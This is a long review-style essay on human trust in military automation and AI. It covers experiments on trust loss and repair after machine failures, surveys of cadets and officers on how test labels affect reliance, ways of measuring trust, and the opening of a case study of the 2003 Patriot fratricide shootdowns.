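The master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026, Old Dominion University) found the opposite. Participants monitored two drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other drone less, even though it never made a mistake.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that expertise helped the pilots tell the drones apart. That is plausible and would be good news for the armed forces, but a study of 13 people can easily miss a moderate effect. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat the experiment with different samples and settings. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that distrust stays with the faulty machine, and Jackson's thesis is a reason not to assume that it does.

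When one AI system fails, it would be sensible to trust some others less. Drones that run the same software share its faults, so a pilot who sees one misidentify a truck in fog should expect the others to do the same. The loss of trust would be miscalibrated only if it extended to drones with different software, or to the same drones in conditions they handle well. An army that buys one model for many purposes should therefore expect a single failure to reduce trust in all its uses, and part of that loss would be justified.

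### Stated trust and actual use

The strong link Muir and Moray found between trust and use doesn't appear to hold in general. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. They also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Surveys of trust after a failure could therefore overstate the damage to adoption.

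Lee's much stronger results are compatible with this because Lee followed the same operators over many trials. One person's trust in automation and use of it can rise and fall together even if the people who trust it most aren't the ones who use it most.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators performed four tasks at once in a simulator and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others. They used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it.

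The type of task and the workload had more influence on whether the aviators used the automation. They were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than communications or system monitoring, and they accepted prompts to switch the automation on more often when their workload was high. Their scores improved as they used it more. However, each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may not be long enough for someone doing four tasks at once to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability.

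Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Trust in the automation fell as workload rose, which seems to contradict the finding about the aviators. But this experiment measured trust, whereas the aviators' response to workload was a change in behavior. A busy person may well trust a machine less and still use it more, for lack of time to do anything else.

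Dietvorst's participants and the aviators also faced different choices. In the admissions studies, participants made one decision that covered all ten forecasts, and a modest fall in confidence was enough to make many of them reject the model. The aviators could switch the automation on or off at any moment, and a large difference in its reliability had no detectable effect on how much they used it. A commander deciding whether a unit may use a system is more like Dietvorst's participants, while an overloaded operator with the system already running is more like the aviators. If this comparison is right, failures may delay adoption mainly by changing commanders' minds, and operators may keep using a system they should no longer trust.

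### Small stakes and visible errors

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. In the first admissions study, the model's forecasts would have earned a participant $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participant's own, so rejecting the model meant giving up about 40 cents. If lives depended on the choice, people might think harder about it, but they might also react more strongly to an error. Pearson and colleagues did find that trust in the human adviser rose as the perceived risk increased.

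The experiments were also short, and most of the participants weren't soldiers. The admissions task took about 20 minutes, and the average participant was in their early twenties. The three experiments with military personnel, by Yeh and Wickens, Ranes and colleagues, and Lyons and colleagues, had only 46 participants in total. None of those participants had to decide whether to keep using a system for months, under orders, in a unit whose other members had their own opinions of it.

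The laboratory aids failed far more often than most armies would tolerate. Yamani describes error rates of about 30% as unrealistically high. Researchers need frequent errors to study their effects in an hour-long session, but a fielded weapon is more likely to work hundreds of times and then fail once, with terrible results. People's responses to thirty trivial mistakes may not predict how they would respond to one that kills someone. A single session also can't show whether users would return to a system after months of good performance.

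Errors were also unusually easy to see, because Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each practice forecast. An intelligence analyst may not learn for months, if ever, whether a label was right, and a language model can write a false statement so fluently that the reader sees no reason to check it. People don't lose trust over errors they never notice, so an untested system could often be wrong and still become popular.

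Most of the experiments also used simulated automation or simple statistical models. CSET's *Trusted Partners* said in 2021 that researchers had studied trust in AI notably less than trust in automated systems and older expert systems. The difference between these systems may matter, because a participant who watches an aid with a fixed error rate can learn roughly how far to trust it. But a language model's accuracy can change with the subject or wording of a question, and its developer may replace it before the user has learned where it fails.

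## Experiments on whether lost trust returns

A failure delays adoption only for as long as its effects last. The most direct laboratory evidence on how long they last comes from experiments on trust repair, which is anything that might restore trust after a failure, from an apology to a run of good performance. People usually regain much of their trust within minutes of a minor failure. Most of the recovery seems to come from the machine working properly again, and messages about the failure usually add little. Researchers know far less about serious failures, or about what happens to trust after the experiment ends.

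### What each kind of repair should change

*Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* (Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, 2023), a study of unmanned ground vehicles, names three beliefs that can lead people to trust a machine: that it is capable (ability), that it is honest and consistent (integrity), and that it acts in their interest (benevolence). Methods of repairing trust differ in which of these beliefs they are meant to change.

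An apology expresses regret, which should persuade users that the machine or the people behind it care about the harm. An explanation gives the cause of the failure, so that users can limit their distrust to the conditions that produced it. A promise is meant to get users to judge the machine by what it does next. *Denial and Empathy*, a study of trust between people at work, describes denial as a way to put the blame elsewhere and seek the benefit of the doubt. Compensation makes up for part of the loss.

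Experimenters often combine these methods of repairing trust. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) list six things an apology may contain, including an explanation, an admission of responsibility and a promise. Studies of apologies may therefore have tested quite different messages, which is probably one reason their results conflict. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust in a robot and three in which they didn't.

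Other ways to repair trust rely on actions. Designers can let users adjust a system to prevent errors they expect. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* links adjustable systems to higher trust, but that doesn't show that being able to adjust a system restores trust after it has failed. Researchers have done very little work on this kind of repair. The machine can also perform well again, which gives users new evidence of its ability. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues combined 69 studies with 7,769 participants. It found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026).

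### An apology from a construction robot

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) asked 30 Virginia Tech students to work with a four-legged robot. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In both tasks the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, as the experimenters had planned, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

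Before anyone had used the robot, average trust was 65.3. In the delivery task, it rose to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and returned to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the drop. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 after the success to 54.1 after the failure, then rose to 61.8 after the apology, a recovery of 38%. The remaining loss looks smaller when measured from the rating before use instead of the rating after the success, and in the delivery task it disappears.

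The apology restored the robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. In the delivery task, ratings of warmth, such as how friendly and pleasant the robot seemed, returned to the high 70s. Ratings of competence had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s and returned only to the low 60s. Although a single failure reduced people's stated trust by a quarter, 90% of participants would still have given the robot another chance at a similar task. After a failure in both tasks, 63% would have.

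Every participant received the apology, so nobody can tell how much trust would have returned without it.

### How much trust returns without an apology

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt did include a comparison group. They showed 64 civilians and 65 members of the Dutch military videos of two house searches, in which a small drone scouted ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. On the second floor it missed either a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which didn't explode. Half the participants then heard the drone explain the sensor fault and apologize, while the others heard nothing. The drone gave one more piece of advice, and participants rated their trust before learning whether that advice was right.

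Among the civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points on a six-point scale after an apology and by 0.34 points without one. Among the military participants, trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and recovered to 3.43, but the apology made no significant difference. Some of them said afterwards that soldiers often admit they were wrong but rarely say they are sorry, so a message in soldiers' own terms might work better. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Still, a message that worked on civilians may not work on a crew.

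In a driving simulator, good performance alone restored drivers' trust after an automated car failed. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, gave 40 drivers a car that twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds and otherwise drove normally. The car gave no apology or explanation. Trust fell at once, was rising again ten seconds after the second failure and fully recovered within the drive. Drivers watched the road more closely during the failures and relaxed as soon as they ended. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* reports a similar result for a wearable robot that helps people grip objects. Once the robot behaved normally again, trust and most measures of behaviour returned to their earlier levels.

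Ebinger and colleagues also showed some drivers the swerves early in the drive and others late, and found that the timing made no difference to trust. But every driver had already completed two 15-minute drives with the automation, so complete newcomers might react differently to an early failure.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured how much an explanation helps trust recover beyond the effect of good performance alone. Thirty-eight people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when called. Half the players saw a message saying only that it was busy, and the rest saw one explaining that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both groups, the robot became available again after 30 seconds and then worked normally. By the end, players who had received the explanation rated their trust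 at 7.89 out of 10, almost the same as before the refusal, while the others rated it at 6.21.

| Experiment | Before the failure | After the failure | At the end | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues, delivery, apology | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting, apology | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |
| Kox and colleagues, civilians, with and without apology | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
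| Kox and colleagues, military, with and without apology | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% |
| Webb and colleagues, explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |
| Webb and colleagues, no explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |

In Webb and colleagues' game, about half the lost trust returned without an explanation, and nearly all of it returned with one. But on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, trust fell almost as much with the explanation (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). The explanation also revealed that the robot had a good reason to refuse, whereas engineers explaining a real malfunction would have to tell operators that the system had failed.

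A 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared a repair with no repair. The repairs had a statistically significant effect, and apologies and explanations did best. But Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). The large recoveries in the table are compatible with this small effect because the meta-analysis measured only what a repair adds, whereas figures such as Naderi's 44% include any recovery that would have happened without one.

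### Explanations, denials and honesty

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared how a robot's good performance and four messages it gave after failures affected people's trust. They analysed the choices of 16 people in a simulated hospital. In each of 60 trials, a participant either sent the robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time alone. After a failure it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. Mangalindan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person's trust is either high or low, and estimated how often each event moved people from one level to the other.

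| Event | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust stayed high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 21% | 100% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure, then denial | 0% | 88% |

A success was twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. The long explanations also described a fix. One said a smudge on the cameras had caused the mistake and a staff member had cleaned the lens. People may have responded more to hearing about the fix than to the extra detail.

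These estimates are rough. Even if participants had sent the robot every time, they would have seen only about 240 failures, spread over four messages and two levels of trust. The gap between 88% for denials and 83% for short explanations could come from a few events.

People with low trust still sent the robot about half the time. At the estimated rates, they would need about 13 trials on average to regain high trust through successes alone, or about 11 if a long explanation followed every failure. When they delivered by hand, low trust never became high, as in the disuse trap.

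The result for denials suggests that developers could keep usage high by blaming the data, the weather or the operator. Mangalindan and colleagues reject this when the robot was at fault, but see no ethical problem with a truthful denial. If a clerk entered the wrong room number, saying so is accurate, and users have no reason to trust the robot less. A false denial may avoid a pause in use for now, but it keeps people relying on a system that still has the fault. That makes a second failure more likely and deprives users of the information they need to guard against it.

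A denial can also backfire when people don't believe it. In Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati's *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. When the breach looked dishonest rather than incompetent, people were more likely to retaliate if the robot denied it. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whether the failure was of competence or integrity.

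In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own mistake kept more credibility than one whose mistake participants discovered through a web page or another chatbot. Participants saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty, although some didn't fully trust the chatbot again. An armed force would probably preserve more trust by announcing a fault itself than by letting a journalist or an auditor find it.

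### Repeated failures and broken promises

Trust recovers less well when failures continue. In a study by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. According to a University of Michigan School of Information press release, *Robot* (2023), none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot after the third mistake. Esterwood warned that a robot that later improves may not get the chance to show it, and Robert warned that people may work around or bypass the robot. The study is the closest laboratory support for Kane and Chaudhry's claim that operators bypass systems they don't trust.

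Webb and colleagues point out that there may not have been enough time for trust to recover before the next failure. A robot that has made three mistakes in a short session also deserves less trust than it did at the start, so participants may have been right to trust it less. Incomplete recovery would be a problem for adoption only if people still avoided the robot after engineers had fixed it, and the experiment didn't include a fix.

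Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, including US Army researchers, tested promises with 20 people who supervised two simulated ground vehicles. Each vehicle stopped once for no reason and didn't ask for help. Half the participants then heard the vehicle promise to ask next time. The promise made the vehicles seem more benevolent, but not more able or honest. The conditions favoured the promises because the vehicles never broke them. Promises are especially risky when failures continue.

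*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) found that a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. The Automotive Research Center's *Situation awareness (SA) and Trust Repair in Multi-Agent Human-Automation Teams*, a summary of its project with the Army, reports that repeated promises did not restore trust or use. The center recommends promises only where errors are likely to be rare and unlikely to persist.

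A vendor who tells a unit that the latest update has solved the problem is making this kind of promise. Testing the update first would make the vendor less likely to break that promise. Testing can therefore prevent failures and also shorten the loss of adoption after one occurs. The usual argument for testing before fielding omits this second benefit.

The reason for a failure also affects how trust recovers. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated military mission in which a human or robotic partner led the participant into danger. An explanation that the partner had failed to detect the threat repaired perceptions of its ability, integrity and benevolence. An explanation that it had knowingly taken the faster and riskier route repaired only perceptions of its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

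Fielding a system without testing it is also a choice to accept risk for the sake of speed. If troops learned that their superiors had made that choice, they might see a later failure less as bad luck and find it harder to forgive. The same malfunction could therefore reduce trust more if officials had skipped the test than if testers had tried and failed to find the fault. This is only a plausible extension of the experiment, which concerned a partner's choice rather than an institution's.

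### Whether people should have trusted the machine again

Whether regained trust is a good outcome depends on how reliable the machine is, but most of these experiments treat it as a success. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust in a robot that helps with bathing fell when the robot began to make mistakes, then returned almost to its original level even though the mistakes continued. People may have decided that the mistakes were too minor to matter, or just got used to them. Similarly, the military participants in the house search regained about half their lost trust before they had any evidence that the drone's next advice was right.

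The scoring in the hospital experiment lets readers check whether high trust was justified. A successful delivery by the robot on its own earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery by remote control earned 30. As the robot succeeded three times in four, sending it on its own earned an average of 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it. Yet people with high trust sent it on its own for every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones. They may have thought the saved effort worth the lost points. But judged by the score they had been told to maximise, they over-trusted the robot, and the messages that best preserved their trust also kept them choosing the lower-scoring option.

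People find it even harder to judge a system when they can't see its errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people conversed repeatedly with AI advisers. Participants matched their reliance to the adviser's quality only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A staff officer who uses a language model to summarise reports rarely gets such feedback, so the officer's continued use would be weak evidence of whether an update had made the summaries more accurate.

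Unlike an apology, a real fix changes the system's next output, but users can't distinguish a fixed system from an unfixed one until they have watched it work for some time. Independent testers could shorten that wait by repeating the trial that the system failed and showing operators the results. Similarly, the participants in Naderi and colleagues' study who were most sceptical of robots cared more about corrective action than about regret. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a robot reporting information should supply photographs, confidence scores and an easy way to check its answer.

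### From one session to months of service

Almost all of this evidence covers minutes or hours. Webb and colleagues' game lasted 20 minutes, the hospital experiment about an hour, and Naderi and colleagues' sessions no more than two hours. Naderi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a repair lasts for days or weeks. Few, if any, field studies seem to follow the users of a real system for months after a serious failure. Even within Naderi and colleagues' sessions, the recovered trust of the 12 participants aged 18 to 24, the age of many junior soldiers, began to slip again after a short pause for reflection.

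The short experiments may be a fair guide to office software, whose users also see results often. They suggest that a minor failure in such software would delay adoption very little. They are a poorer guide to a weapon that its crew seldom uses in combat. Exercises could show the crew sooner whether a repair worked, but only if they reproduced the conditions of the failure.

Crews also change, and new members who didn't experience the failure might be willing to try the system. But rotation also removes people who have seen it work since the repair, and new members may still learn of the failure through training and the unit's habits. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger. The studies described here examined individuals, but an experiment could replace some members of a team after a failure and measure how much the new ones use the system.

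The largest gap in these experiments is that none involved a death. The worst outcomes were lost points, missing foam bricks and a bomb that didn't go off. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that repairing trust is harder than building it, because people have to overcome negative emotions and fear of further harm as well as revise their expectations. Those emotions and that fear would presumably be much stronger after a system had killed a colleague. Compensation was the most effective repair in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), but nobody can make up for a death the way a robot can replace a missing brick.

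After a fatal failure, commanders may also suspend a system or limit it to certain modes until an investigation ends, even if the crew would have trusted it again within a week. Experiments on individual users can't measure that delay, and the institutional response to the 2003 Patriot shootdowns is more relevant to it than any laboratory study.

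## What surveys show about testing and willingness to use AI

Hearing that a system has been tested could make people more willing to rely on it, even if they have never used it. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave people advice from a machine and varied the description of its testing. They ran it first on the public in nine countries and then on cadets at West Point. The information about testing had a small effect on the public and a larger one on the cadets.

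### A test label in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

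Some recommendations came from an adviser described as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and others from one described as "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. When the adviser was an AI, the first description raised the share of answers that people changed by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly one answer in 60. People changed about 23% of their answers overall. Their knowledge and experience of AI mattered more than the description, with the predicted share of changed answers ranging from 16% to 25% depending on that background.

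The wording limits what this result shows about testing. Both descriptions mention training as well as testing, and a participant might reasonably expect a better-trained algorithm to do better even if nobody had tested it. The descriptions also compare finished testing with unfinished testing, rather than with no testing. Neither gives test results, which in a real report might be bad.

Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether each recommendation was right, regardless of the adviser's label. The "tested" AI was therefore no more accurate than the other one, but people had no way to know this and followed it more often. The result shows that a test label can raise trust without any increase in reliability.

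The label had less influence on people whose general trust in AI was below average. This is a problem for the argument that testing speeds adoption, because sceptics are the people who most need persuading.

### The same experiment at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

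| Group | Answers changed, testing complete | Answers changed, testing under way | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% | 3.9 points |
| Young, university-educated public | 11.7% | 11.4% | 0.3 points |

The difference among the cadets is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference among the public could easily be. These figures combine advice from AI and from human analysts, which the cadets followed about equally often (6.5% and 6.1%). Kahn and colleagues report overall rates about twice as high elsewhere in the paper (14% for the cadets and 23% for the public), so the comparison between labels is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

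Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education taught the cadets to look for evidence that a system works. Skill at the task is another possible explanation, since people who can do the task unaided may be better able to judge whether to listen to the AI. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, whereas the young civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. In the nine-country survey too, people with perfect practice scores changed about 20% of their answers when the AI had finished testing and 16% when it hadn't, while people with poor scores paid little attention to the label. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

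The cadets were less prone to over-trust. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, but that figure probably overstates under-trust. Its totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

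The cadets, who will soon command soldiers, took more notice of an adviser when they were told that its testing was complete, which is encouraging for the argument about testing. But they still rarely changed their minds, and the experiment ended before they could learn that the adviser had failed. A label saying that testing is complete might help preserve trust after a failure by persuading users that the error was unusual. It might also raise their expectations and make the disappointment worse, as high expectations may have done for the students in Dzindolet's experiments. Researchers could check by showing the label to half the participants and then having the aid make an obvious mistake for everyone.

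### What senior officers want to know

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer than cadets to decisions about which systems an army uses. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, and asked officers to rate their trust on a five-point scale. The table converts the features' effects on trust to a scale from 0 to 100.

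| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +9 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +7 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +5 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −9 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −31 |

The sample was small. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes it as a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers that doesn't represent the US military. The officers produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations.

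Testing wasn't one of the nine features, so the survey can't show whether officers would trust a system more for having passed a test. It does show that they care about things a test can measure. The officers were told how precise the system was, but outside a survey someone has to establish that. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent in any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. This officer might accept a system that tested at 96 percent, but presumably not one that tested at 90 percent. Test results can therefore delay adoption as well as speed it, and they should delay it when the system is poor.

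In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve AI they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and Lushenko (2023) proposed that the American public's willingness to use AI similarly exceeds its trust in it. If commanders commonly approve AI they don't trust, low trust will delay fielding less than Kane and Chaudhry expect. The delay might come later, from operators who receive a system their superiors approved with misgivings, or there might be no delay.

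### How testers measure trust

According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), military testers once had to infer trust from how much people relied on a system. They therefore couldn't test whether trust leads to reliance, because the same behaviour was evidence of both. To address this, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire with nine items. Four are about how well the user understands the system, and five are about how well the user thinks it performs.

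The two scores can show different problems. An operator who rates a system's performance highly but doesn't understand it may trust it too much and needs training in its limits. An operator who understands the system but rates its performance poorly may be right, in which case engineers need to improve it. In the developers' tests with military-affiliated and civilian participants, TOAST scores predicted answers about related attitudes. This is good evidence that TOAST measures an attitude, but not that its scores predict whether a unit will still be using the system a year later.

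TOAST is one of many trust surveys. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 published ones, which vary widely in quality. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, examined whether one of the most popular is biased towards high scores. Such a bias would matter little when testers use the same survey to compare two versions of a system, but a great deal if officials set a pass mark.

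A survey score alone can't show that trust is calibrated. Analysts who give the vehicle-labelling aid a high score might be using it well or accepting every label. Testers have to record how often analysts accept its labels in each condition and compare that with how often the labels are right. If analysts accept 90% of its labels in fog, where only 60% are right, they over-trust it there, whatever score they give it. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with measures of behaviour and physical responses, since a survey captures only what users are aware of.

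The West Point study shows that attitudes and behaviour can diverge widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, general trust in AI averaged 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the young civilians, yet the cadets changed their answers about half as often. Patton and Wickens likewise found only a weak link between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. Surveys of people who already work with a system, such as those of F-16 pilots, come closer to measuring adoption than surveys of people who have just been introduced to one.

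In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense tells developmental testers to examine calibrated trust while a system is still being built, so that the findings can influence its design and the plan for how units will use it. At that stage, developers can still move a confusing warning or add a confidence score cheaply. But according to the guidebook, frequent changes to AI systems make it harder to generalise from any one test. The same must apply to trust scores. Razin and Alexander want testers to keep measuring trust after fielding, and to give operators enough time with a system during a test for their trust to develop.

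### Distrust that testing may not reach

People who work with the Air Force often describe trust as an obstacle to using AI. At an Air Force conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, argued that an airman with seconds to respond to a mass drone attack must already trust the weapon enough to press the button (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). Hiatt expects people to begin by approving each of the AI's decisions and eventually have no role in them. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to pilots' trust in drone wingmen (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

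Other proposed remedies have less to do with testing. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Air Force must also tell operators how far they are responsible for what an autonomous system does. A drone wingman might save a pilot by distracting an enemy, but the same behaviour might cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. A better accuracy figure won't necessarily reassure a pilot who fears being blamed for that collision.

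These are informed opinions about how to build trust, and Hiatt also has a commercial interest in the answer. Because they don't include counts of airmen who refused to use a system, they can't show how much delay distrust causes or how much of that delay testing would remove.

### Who decides what counts as trustworthy

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025) that the Pentagon has never settled who defines trustworthy AI. In Plummer's account, engineers would define it by technical assurance, such as laboratory tests and resistance to tampering. Lawyers and compliance officers would look for explainable decisions, human control and compatibility with allies' systems. Operators would judge a system by whether people adopt it and whether it performs reliably on the battlefield.

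Plummer wants the operators' definition to prevail. Plummer thinks engineers would build secure but brittle systems or spend heavily on ones that never reach the field, and lawyers would mainly make sure that someone could take the blame. Plummer recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Plummer therefore wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or operational use, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer to settle disputes between the three groups.

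The surveys suggest that the three definitions of trust are less opposed than they appear. International regulation raised trust in AI among the officers Lushenko surveyed almost as much as high precision did, and several of them said they distrusted systems without human oversight. The cadets took more notice of an adviser whose testing was complete. Compliance and technical assurance both seem to be part of what military users mean by trust, although war college students and cadets may not answer as a missile crew would.

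Plummer's own test of operators' trust is partly an engineering test. Plummer would ask whether a system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, fits in with other command post systems without needing an engineer, and fails gracefully, all of which evaluators can measure in a good operational test. The radio example supports testing in the field as well as in the laboratory, so Plummer's objection is really to tests that leave out the users and their conditions.

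Defining trustworthiness by adoption is risky because people also adopt systems that don't deserve trust. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, and that merely appearing transparent can raise it. If a programme's funding depended on operators' confidence, its managers could improve the score with a smoother interface or a reassuring label, without fixing the system's errors. Plummer would weigh operators' trust alongside cybersecurity and operational test results, which offers some protection. Measuring whether operators rely on the system where it performs well and check it where it doesn't would be safer still. An analyst who refused the vehicle labels in fog would then count in the system's favour, even though usage figures would show a lost user.

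## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, and similar limits were still in force in 2017. These restrictions look very much like the long delay that supporters of testing warn about, although Patriot's crews had trusted the system too much, and testers had seen it target friendly aircraft years before the war.

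Much of the public evidence comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to make its crews more vigilant. He has read classified reports on the shootdowns. But he had also warned the Army before the shootdowns, which is a reason to check his account against the other inquiries, and they mostly agree with it.

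### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who hesitates allows the launch.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war a missed warhead would do far more harm than a wasted shot. Patriot works much lower, where both friendly and enemy aircraft fly. Hawley calls Patriot's rules for classifying targets "brittle", meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The automatic mode also gave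 operators few chances to intervene. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was proud of the results and became much more willing to rely on that mode.

GAO concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9% of the reported intercepts (Boese, *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that most of the interceptors had exploded in the sky and that people on the ground mistook the explosions for hits. The Army therefore trusted the automatic mode partly because nobody had noticed these failures at the time.

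### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, the Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the public summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for them.

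The software had compared the aircraft's flight path with its criteria for such missiles. Because those criteria covered the many types available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, they were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them.

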